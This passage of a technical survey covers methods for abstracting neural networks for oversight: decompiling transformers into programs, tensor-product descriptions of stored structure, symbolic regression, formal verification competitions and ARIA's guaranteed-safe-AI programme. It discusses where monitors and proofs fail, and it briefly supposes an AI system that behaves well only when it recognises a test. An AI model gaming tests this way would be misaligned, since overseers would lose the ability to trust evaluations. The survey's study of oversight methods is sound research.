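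Next, they try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with entries from a library of simple, named operations. For example, one entry selects earlier positions with the same value as the current one, and another selects the position just before it. They keep a replacement only if the program still matches the network. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of output projections (which turn a variable into scores for the next token) and 19 per cent of MLP operations. People have to use their own judgement to interpret the rest, by looking at the matrix or trying sample inputs.

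The results can be very short. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program to three lines. In simplified notation:

```
shares = aggregate(token)
scores = project(shares)
answer = softmax(scores)
```

The first line averages the token lists over the whole string. For "abac", ignoring the markers around the string, this gives 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. The second line turns these shares into scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities. The four-layer network does the task the same way as the one-layer network, although it could have used a far more complicated method.

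### Programs for copying and for brackets

Another task is to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. The network reads a start marker, the string and a separator, and then must repeat the string. Suppose the string is 14 23 6 9 and the network has just written the first token, 14.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
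| Token before it | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |

The first pair of select and aggregate operations fills in the bottom row by storing the previous token at each position. The second pair compares the current token, 14, with the bottom row. It matches at position 3, where the token is 23, so 23 is the next output. When 23 is the current token, the match is at position 4 and the output is 6. No ordinary token follows 9 in the string, so a built-in bias toward the end marker finishes the copy. A special rule for the separator produces the first token.

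A reader can also use this program to work out when the network should fail. If 14 occurred twice in the string, two positions would match, and the aggregate operation would mix the tokens that followed them. Testing the network on permitted strings would not reveal this failure, because none of them contains a repeated token.

The second example uses brackets, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, nested at most four deep. An automaton would keep track of the depth, with one state for each value from zero to four. The transformer's program has no such states. It calculates what share of the tokens so far are a, b and the start marker. It allows a closing bracket if there are more a's than b's, and allows the string to end if the numbers are equal. To decide whether another opening bracket would be too deep, it checks whether

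share of a − share of b < 4 × share of the start marker

Each string has only one start marker, so the marker's share serves as the unit for counting. This unit shrinks as the string grows, from 1/9 after nine tokens to less than 1/100 after 101. The network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent on strings of up to 100 tokens to 98.3 per cent on strings of 101 to 150, possibly because the unit had become smaller. An automaton could describe the correct behaviour equally well, but it would not reveal this weakness.

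### Networks that could and could not be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they tried many settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs. They counted a network as decompiled if some pruned program matched it on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network learned to handle the longer inputs and could be decompiled. No network learned to handle longer inputs on the other three, which were copying strings with repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. None of those networks could be decompiled. The other 17 tasks were formal languages, including the seven Tomita languages. Fourteen networks generalised to longer strings, and nine of these could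 be decompiled.

The pattern supports a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues (2024) that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. The five exceptions fit less well, because those networks scored 100 per cent at every length but could not be decompiled. All five failed because a constant could not replace the division in layer normalisation. One of them had learned brackets nested up to three deep, although decompilation worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. It would be odd if only the depth-3 network had no readable program. More likely, the program exists in a form that the method can't handle, a possibility that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

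Huang and colleagues also tried to decompile six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did much worse on the longest inputs. They required each program to match its network only on the short inputs. The method found such programs for three of the networks but not for the other three, even though those also did their tasks almost perfectly on short inputs. The three programs it found would not help somebody investigating the failures, because they stop matching the networks on the longer inputs where the networks go wrong.

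So the method works best on networks that already behave well, while overseers mostly need explanations of the ones that don't. Huang and colleagues take a failed decompilation to mean that the network probably relies on tangled heuristics. But failure would be an unreliable warning sign for overseers, because it would have flagged the five perfect networks above and can also miss bad ones. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on a task that interleaves several strings, none generalised, but two could still be decompiled.

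The same experiment, run on all eight algorithmic tasks, shows that the recovered program can depend on a network's random starting weights. For finding the most frequent character, all ten networks yielded the same three-line program, even though pruning had left them with seven different patterns of connections. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, the seven networks that could be decompiled yielded four different programs. So a recovered program, like ProbGuard's Markov chain, may be out of date once a developer retrains the network.

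### What a 90 per cent match permits

Before pruning, the program is guaranteed to agree with the network on every input if the assumption about layer normalisation holds exactly. After pruning, the evidence for agreement is a fidelity score on random samples. The score is fairly strict, since a program matches the network on a string only if the two agree at every scored position. The final programs matched on 95 per cent of inputs on average. But the 90 per cent threshold, which Huang and colleagues chose "based on common sense", allows a program to disagree with the network on up to one input in ten.

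That is a problem if the inputs in question are the ones where the network fails. One of their copying networks got 99.1 per cent of the longest strings right. A program that copied every string perfectly would match it on about 99 per cent of them and easily pass, yet it would contain no trace of the network's mistakes. A program at this threshold can show how the network does a task when it succeeds, but it comes with no guarantee of soundness. (Some researchers try to close this gap by proving how much the omitted parts could change the output.)

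Huang and colleagues hope that a language model contains small programs for particular jobs. They don't expect to turn the whole model into a short program, since it has to learn grammar, facts and thousands of other things from its training text. There is some evidence that such small programs exist. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, as the copying program does. But nobody has yet used D-RASP to extract such a program from a language model. The method was also built for the way GPT-2 represents positions, and most newer models represent them differently.

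### Describing what a network stores

In a large language model, the data that the program works on may be easier to describe than the program itself. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines how networks store data whose parts have a particular arrangement, such as lists, sentences and lines of code.

If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. To distinguish the two, the network has to connect each word with its place in the sentence. In 1990 Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed doing this with a tensor product representation. Each element (here, a word) is a filler with a vector f, and each position is a role with a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r.

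We can do this by hand with very short vectors. If we leave out the verb, we can use cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1).

| Sentence | Sum of word vectors | First row of the summed grid | Second row of the summed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The sums of the word vectors are identical but the grids differ, so the order is preserved. A trained network's vectors will not look so tidy. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow the summed grid to be stretched, rotated and shifted, which gives the full formula:

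encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether this equation describes a given network. A researcher first chooses the fillers and roles, then fits the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's results are as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, the researcher replaces the network's vectors with the equation's results and runs the rest of the network. If the network still gives correct answers, the equation has captured what the later parts need.

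### Lists and full stops

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of three tasks and four designs. Bidirectional roles, which give a letter's distance from both ends of the list, worked best. With them, average accuracy was above 99 per cent for eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent for the other.

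These successes are more convincing because the equation can also fail. When every letter had the same role, so that the equation didn't encode order, the networks did badly. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours also did worse than bidirectional roles, although there were 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional ones, so the good results can't just come from having more numbers to adjust. When the task was to alphabetize the letters, which doesn't depend on their original order, the equation without order worked well.

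McCoy and colleagues then studied seven open-weight language models, the largest being Gemma-3-27b. They looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, since that is the first point at which the model has processed all of it. To check what the vector contained, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed the words perfectly from both the models' real vectors and the equation's vectors. For lists of three to five nouns, the equation's vectors worked about as well as the real ones.

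With more complicated sentences, the equation's vectors worked better than the real ones they approximated. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, the network reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from the real vectors and 96 per cent from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy version of the structure and that the equation is a clean version. That seems plausible, but an overseer who read only the equation would think that the model represents these sentences much more reliably than it does.

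### Replacing the input of a language model

The full-stop experiments show that the information is present, but not that the language models use it, because a newly trained network extracted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b. They gave it arithmetic problems, logical syllogisms, short Python programs to execute, and three kinds of sentence-rewriting task, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They replaced the model's vectors for the whole problem in every layer, leaving only those for the fixed instructions and formatting unchanged. The model then had to write its answer from the replacements. The work on this one model took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

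The best roles were specific to each task. One role in the Python task was "second letter in the list that is the value of x". Each token's vector also had to include the tokens before it, with roles that recorded how each earlier token was related to the current one. With these roles, the model did nearly as well on all six tasks as it did with its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic.

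These scores measure how often the replacement answers correctly, not how often it gives the same answer as the original. The difference hardly matters for most of the tasks, because GPT-OSS-20b was right more than 94 per cent of the time, but on syllogisms it was right only 76 per cent of the time. If the version with replaced vectors also scored 76 per cent, the two could have been right on exactly the same problems, or both right on as few as 52 per cent of all problems. An overseer who wants to understand the model's errors would need to know how far the two sets of correct answers overlap.

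### Editing one part at a time

If the equation is right, researchers should be able to change one part of what the model has stored without disturbing the rest. For example, to change Q, M, Z to Q, M, U, one subtracts the equation's vector for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and adds the vector for "U in third place". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS-20b. On average, 90.3 per cent of edits made the model respond as if the input itself had changed.

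Some of these edits changed a filler. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, for example, replacing the stored 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In the Python task, edits successfully changed which function the model applied 95 per cent of the time, and which variable it applied the function to 96 per cent of the time. Other edits moved a word or phrase to a new role. After one such edit, the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Moving an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time, and moving a longer phrase, such as "near the gardener", worked 89.2 per cent of the time.

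The edits also show where the model stores this information. McCoy and colleagues could usually change a word by editing only the vector at its own position, but to move a word to a different role they also had to edit the vectors of later words, or the success rate fell sharply. A monitor that examined one position at a time could therefore identify the words correctly and still misjudge who did what to whom.

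McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks combine fillers with roles or just have a separate vector for every pair. They fitted the equation without any examples of certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If the vectors for different pairs were unrelated, one could only guess the order of the n letters in unfamiliar places, with a 1 in n! chance of success (1 in 6 for three letters). The equation did much better than that in every case except for one type of transformer that interleaved letters and for GPT-OSS-20b's arithmetic.

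Together, the edits and the unfamiliar pairs are good evidence that the equation describes something these networks use. But other descriptions might pass the same tests, which is a limitation of causal tests in general.

### What the equation leaves out

Researchers have to supply the roles. For the equation to represent "polite" as describing the tourists, a parsing program written by McCoy and colleagues must first work out that it does. The equation then shows how the model stores this fact, but the parsing program has already done the hard part of reading the sentence. In principle a computer could find the roles, and in 2020 McCoy's co-author Soulos published a version of DISCOVER that does this for recurrent networks. The 2026 study deliberately uses tasks whose structure people already understand, but nobody has a list of roles for the situations in which an AI agent might misbehave.

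An equation can also fit a network well while describing more structure than the network has. Bidirectional roles contain more information than left-to-right roles, so an equation with bidirectional roles would fit even a network that encodes only positions counted from the left. To find out what the network encodes, one would have to remove parts of the equation until it no longer fit. McCoy and colleagues did not do this, because they wanted to know whether networks have this type of structure at all.

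The equation's biggest omission is the computation. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products, and they leave open how a network builds these vectors and how later layers use them. When GPT-OSS-20b multiplies 3 by −4, the equation describes how the model has stored the problem, but not how its weights compute the answer. The equation therefore complements D-RASP, which describes every step but so far only in small networks.

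### Fitting formulas to components

Both methods assume a particular form in advance, a RASP program in one case and fillers with roles in the other. Symbolic regression assumes much less. It searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search starts with many candidates built from operations such as addition and multiplication, then repeatedly alters, combines and simplifies them. It returns a list of formulas, from short, approximate ones to longer, more accurate ones.

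*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that can approximate any component of a network with formulas. It records the component's inputs and outputs while the network runs, fits a separate formula to each output number, and can then replace the component with the formulas. The rest of the network can continue training after the replacement.

Formulas are much easier to find one component at a time. Imagine a system of particles in which each particle's acceleration is a function a of the total force on it, and each force is a function b of two particles' positions. If there are 1,000 plausible formulas for each function, there are a million combinations to try when searching for both at once. If a network computes a and b in separate components, each can be searched for on its own, which leaves only 2,000 formulas to try. Tan and colleagues trained networks with this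 structure on four simulated systems, including springs and electric charges, and recovered the correct force law in all four, while a search on the raw data failed.

These successes depend on a simple law to find and a network built to learn it. Tan and colleagues cite Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers to predict the motion of planets. The predictions were accurate, but the formulas fitted to them were not Newton's law of gravitation and differed from one sample to the next. This result is also useful to an overseer, because it suggests that the model's accuracy may not carry over to new situations.

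Another experiment had a result similar to the one with the full stops. Tan and colleagues trained a network on a simulation of the Lorenz system, a set of equations with chaotic behaviour, and replaced the network's central component with formulas. The original network predicted the one trajectory it had been trained on better than the formulas did, but the formulas did much better on average over 200 new trajectories. A scientist who wants to understand the Lorenz system would welcome this, but the formulas can't be a faithful account of the network on those new trajectories, since they don't reproduce its errors.

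Tan and colleagues replaced between one and seven MLP layers in language models with formulas, mainly to save computing power. The models processed text 2 to 19 per cent faster and used up to 18.7 per cent less memory, but they became worse at predicting the next token. An MLP layer produces far too many numbers to fit a formula to each, so Tan and colleagues first compressed its inputs and outputs to a smaller set of directions. At most settings, this compression alone made the predictions almost as bad, so the formulas themselves added little to the loss.

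The trade was still a good one for efficiency, because no open model of similar size in the comparison was both faster and more accurate. It helps less with understanding the model. The variables in the force laws were distances and charges, but the compressed directions in a language model are mixtures of many activations and usually have no names. An engineer can use a short formula in such variables to run the layer with less computation, even when an overseer cannot learn from it what the layer does.

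## The view that an abstraction must come with a proof

A recovered program that matches its network on 95 per cent of inputs may still be wrong about an input that causes an accident. An automaton or a Markov chain built from recorded runs has the same weakness. Some researchers therefore accept a description only if it comes with a proof that it covers every input in a stated range, and they care less about whether a person can read it.

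Their case starts with the number of tests an overseer would need. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion takes about 3 billion. A service that answers a billion requests a week might still fail every week. A weekly failure may be acceptable if it produces a rude reply, but not if it causes a plane crash.

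Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that even these figures hold only if the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a million safe test miles may not mean that the next million will be safe. ChatGPT went through months of testing, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. The paper compares AI with early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

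Their position paper proposes "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, assuming the world model is right, that the system meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is below some bound. For the household robot, the world model would describe how stoves, doors and robots behave, and the specification would be the ten-minute rule. The verifier would have to cover every situation the model allows, whereas ProbGuard estimated its probabilities from 30 runs.

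### Following every input at once

The interval bounds and zonotopes for the small network f are examples of abstract interpretation, which runs a network on sets of numbers instead of single numbers. Each operation returns a set that contains every value the real operation could produce, and possibly others. Since this holds at every step, the final set contains every possible output. The extra values can accumulate from layer to layer. Albarghouthi warns that the method can therefore make "stupid mistakes", but says it works well in practice.

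One remedy is to cut the input region into pieces and bound the output on each piece separately. For f, we can tighten the 0-to-2 range by cutting the square into four quarters. In the quarter where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5, x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 1, the second ReLU always gives 0, and the output is at most 1. In the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5, each ReLU gives at most 0.5, so the output is again at most 1. The same reasoning applies to the other two quarters, and the four bounds together prove that f never exceeds 1.

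This is called branch and bound. The computation it needs grows quickly with the number of inputs, because halving every input range gives 2 pieces for one input, 4 for two and 2^3072 for a small colour image. For larger networks, verifiers usually branch on the neurons instead, treating a ReLU's active and inactive states as separate cases.

### Merging neurons

Abstract interpretation simplifies the values inside a network but leaves the network as it is. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, simplify the network itself. They merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network never exceeds some limit, neither does the original. The method also covers more complicated properties, because a few extra neurons can reduce them to a limit on a single output.

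Some pairs of neurons cannot be merged safely. If raising neuron A raises the output and raising neuron B lowers it, a merged neuron would need a value at least as high as A's and no higher than B's, which is usually impossible. Elboher and colleagues therefore first sort the neurons in two ways. A neuron is "pos" if its outgoing weights are all positive and "neg" if they are all negative. It is "inc" if raising its value raises the network's output and "dec" if raising its value lowers the output.

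Most neurons in a trained network fit none of these categories, so the method replaces each one with copies. All the copies have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same value, but they divide the outgoing connections between them. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and another keeps the negative ones. The method then works backwards from the output, splitting each copy again so that one part feeds only inc neurons and the other only dec neurons. The network still computes the same function, but it may now have four times as many hidden neurons.

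Two neurons can be merged if they are in the same layer and the same category. The new neuron gets its weights as follows:

- Each incoming weight is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

Take this network, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(2x1 − 3x2)

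Both hidden neurons have an outgoing weight of +1, so both are pos and inc. The larger weight from x1 is 2 and the larger weight from x2 is −1. The outgoing weights add up to 2, which gives

merged y = 2 · ReLU(2x1 − x2)

| Input (x1, x2) | Original output | Merged output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The merged output is never lower than the original because the inputs are not negative. Since x1 ≥ 0, 2x1 − x2 is at least x1 − x2, and since x2 ≥ 0, it is also at least 2x1 − 3x2. ReLU never reverses an order, so the merged neuron's value is at least as high as each of the two values it replaces, and doubling it gives at least their sum. The argument fails with negative inputs. At (−1, −2), the original network gives 5 and the merged network gives 0. Deeper layers don't have this problem, since their inputs are outputs of earlier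 ReLUs and can't be negative.

For dec neurons, the smaller weights make the merged neuron's value too low, and lowering a dec neuron raises the output. So every merge, whether of inc or dec neurons, errs toward a higher output, and merges can be repeated until each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

### Undoing a merge

Since 2x1 − x2 is at most 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, the merged network's output never exceeds 4. This proves that y never exceeds 4 either.

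Suppose the safety limit is 3.5 instead. The verifier now finds that the merged network gives 4 at (1, 0), which looks like a violation. But the original network gives 3 there, so the counterexample is false and the merge has to be undone. With the two neurons separate again, simple intervals are enough to prove the limit, because the first neuron is at most 1 and the second at most 2, so y is at most 3.

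This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In a larger network, the program has to choose which neuron to split off, and Elboher and colleagues use the false counterexample to make that choice. For each original neuron, they multiply how much merging changed its incoming weights by how much it changed the neuron's value on that input, then split off the neuron with the largest product. The loop always ends as long as the verifier finishes each check, because in the worst case it undoes every merge and returns to the original network.

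### What merging gained

Elboher and colleagues added merging to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and has 300 hidden neurons. They tried to prove that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. They also checked robustness, meaning that a small change to a particular input doesn't change the advice. Each query had a 20-hour time limit.

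| | Two properties on all 45 networks | Robustness around sampled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Average size of the network that settled the query (original: 310 nodes) | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

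The medians cover only the queries that Marabou solved both with and without merging. On the harder properties, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. On robustness queries, Marabou with merging was hundreds of times faster when it worked, but it failed on 88 more queries than Marabou alone.

Surprisingly, for the harder properties, the networks used to settle the queries were larger than the originals, because copying neurons in preparation had raised the number of hidden neurons to as many as 1,200, and merging removed only some of them. Elboher and colleagues presume these networks were still easier to verify because many original neurons remained merged.

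So merging produced an abstraction for a computer to reason about. An overseer wouldn't learn much from reading 385 nodes of maxima and sums. What a person would read is the property and the verdict, which is a very different use of an abstraction from the three-line programs that Huang and colleagues recovered. (Other researchers try to get both at once, by building the proof out of an explanation of how the network works.)

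### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verdict can be wrong if the software that produces it has bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Some of these errors were harmless for safety. One tool had 955 errors, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winning tool had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

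When a verifier reports that a network is unsafe, it gives a counterexample that anyone can check by running it through the network. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recommend that verifiers also write out a proof, which a small separate program checks. If the checker is correct, nobody has to trust the verifier, which is large and optimised for speed. The verifier Marabou can already write such proofs, and researchers have built a checker for them in Imandra, a language suited to proving programs correct.

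These proofs are trees with a branch for every case the verifier considered, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The verifier also has to run without some of its shortcuts, including merging, because the proof format doesn't support them. Until now, an overseer therefore couldn't have both a smaller network and a checkable proof.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining abstraction with proof production by splitting the proof into two parts. The first shows that the smaller, abstract network has the property. The second shows that this network over-approximates the original, so the original has the property too.

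They use a different kind of merging, from a tool called CORA. It removes neurons with similar ranges and adds the range of their total contribution to the next layer. In the example above, ReLU(x1 − x2) always lies between 0 and 1, so removing that neuron gives

y = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + [something between 0 and 1]

At (1, 0) this allows any value from 2 to 3, and the true output is 3. Proving that the range is correct takes only interval arithmetic, which is easy to check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect the combined proofs to be much shorter, but they describe the work as preliminary and have not yet measured the reduction.

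Even a perfect proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for outputs so close to a limit that different programs place them on different sides of it. A few verifiers account for rounding, but a proof for one computer may not hold for another that adds the same numbers in a different order.

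### Working backwards from dangerous outputs

All these methods start from a range of inputs and work out what the network can do. An overseer might prefer to start from a dangerous output and find which inputs cause it. These inputs are called the pre-image, and computing it exactly is intractable for most networks. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* introduced a way to compute compact descriptions of the pre-image by working backward through the network layer by layer. It produces an over-approximation, which contains every dangerous input and perhaps some safe ones, and an under-approximation, which contains only dangerous inputs but may miss some.

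The monitor that should warn whenever the output of f will exceed 0.9 shows the difference. The output exceeds 0.9 only if one input is above 0.9 and the other is below 0.1, so a monitor that warns under this condition never misses a dangerous input. This rule is an over-approximation, and it raises some false alarms, for instance at (0.92, 0.08), where the output is 0.84. Warning only if one input is above 0.95 and the other is below 0.05 is an under-approximation, which never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous inputs, such as (0.93, 0.01). Both rules fit on one line and come with a proof, which is not true of the surrogate or the 0-to-2 range.

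Real networks rarely allow such tidy rules. ReLU turns every negative number into 0, so an output of 0 could have come from infinitely many values. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) notes that pre-images are in general unbounded and that plain intervals are useless for describing them. A later method, *PREMAP* (2024), describes the pre-image with a collection of flat-sided shapes. On nine small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its under-approximations reached the target of 90 per cent of the true pre-image's size, and its over-approximations were within 110 per cent of it. Whether a person could use the result depends on how many shapes it takes. These tasks also had few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, so an engineer can picture a region described in terms of them, but not one described in terms of 150,000 pixel values.

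### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition is the best guide to what is practical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a refined version of bound propagation that uses linear formulas in the inputs as bounds. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

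| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a model of the drone | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state from a given region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of 30 numbers gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is appropriate in given situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel slightly doesn't change the label |
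| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly doesn't change the label |

The 94 per cent success rate makes the field look slightly more capable than it is. Almost a third of the problems concerned the tiny sentence classifiers. A deliberately basic tool, which tries a quick attack and then computes bounds without branching, settled 1,551 problems. The result for the largest network in the table is also less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the properties tested allow only one pixel to change.

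The difficulty of verification depends on the network's design and the strength of the property, as well as on the network's size. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, which also made transformers harder to decompile. The competition includes image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of those networks, and it still ran out of time on about 5 per cent of them overall and 14 per cent for one network. That network classified 85 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier could prove that it was both correct and robust on only 60 per cent.

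No benchmark in the regular track comes close to a modern language model, which has at least ten thousand times as many parameters as the transformers in the table. The sentence classifiers come closest, and their benchmark shows how much a proof about text can leave out. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings, and used a separate language model to turn each one into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the rewordings of each sentence. A proof shows that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

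### Harm has no formal definition

The most serious objection to this programme is that nobody knows how to write down what it should prove, and a faster verifier would not change that. Aircraft advice is unusually easy to specify, because "far away" and "clear of conflict" can be expressed in the network's own inputs and outputs. Robustness proofs avoid the problem by showing only that a network's label doesn't change when the input changes slightly. This requires no definition of a cat, so the proof can also hold for a network that labels a cat as a dog with high confidence.

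"The assistant never writes anything harmful" can't be handled in either way. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger somebody else, so whether it is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. A list of banned phrases would be formal, but a proof that the assistant never produces them would give little information about harm. Using a second neural network to judge harm would also give a formal specification, but the proof would show only that the assistant never writes anything the judge labels as harmful, including on inputs where the judge is wrong.

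The same objection applies to the world model. A proof that the robot always returns to the stove within ten minutes may assume that the kitchen door never jams. If the door does jam, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will return in time to prevent a fire.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "causes" is easy to formalise, and they suggest three responses. Developers can define harm for one setting at a time, which is far easier for a power grid than for conversation. They can require a system to satisfy several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that less depends on any one of them. Developers can also make the world model an over-approximation that allows everything that might happen, including jammed doors. But a model that allows too much may, like the 0-to-2 range for f, include failures that could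 never happen and leave the verifier unable to prove anything useful.

Ammann (2026) gives a further reply in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of a British government research programme. Once computers produce and check the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people should spend their time auditing those. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare what happens with what the world model allows. Such a monitor could detect that the door had jammed, though perhaps too late to help.

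This is the programme's best answer, and I think an honest one, because a specification of a few pages is much easier to argue about than billions of weights. But it helps only where somebody can write such a specification. If every specification on the list omits the same harm, the proof won't cover that harm either.

### From safe AI systems to verified software

The programme behind Ammann's plan has moved towards things that are easier to specify. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 under Dalrymple, who is now its technical advisor. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their outputs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.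 The programme has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general verification tools, because frontier models improved faster than expected.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the total budget at £59 million and lists cybersecurity as the main application. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

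ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the specification problem. Still, this approach suits software better than conversation, because programmers can often state precisely what a piece of code must never do. It also removes the need to describe the network, since an overseer who can check a proof about a program doesn't need to know how the AI system that wrote it works or whether that system is trustworthy. The approach covers code and control systems, but not the advice a chatbot gives.

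## Proofs built from an interpretation of the network

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use a network's weights but no explanation of how the network does its task. Some researchers expect such an explanation to make proofs shorter, and the small network f shows why. Branch and bound split the square into four pieces to prove that f never exceeds 1. If we have already shown that f computes the gap between its inputs, the split is unnecessary, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart.

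Proofs can also test interpretations. A description that is true and captures the network's mechanism should shorten a proof about the network. If a description doesn't shorten the proof, it may be missing something.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

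Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and found two mechanisms, which they then confirmed in all 151. The head attends more to larger numbers, and it copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 12, 60, 3, 58, the 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 58, and the 12 and the 3 get almost none. The hardest lists are ones like 59, 60, 59, 59, where the 60 should still get about 53 per cent of the attention.

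This account is only approximately true. The order of the numbers affects attention slightly, copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, and the last number has a small direct effect on the output. A proof has to cover these deviations, so Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained takes the values that would hurt accuracy most.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

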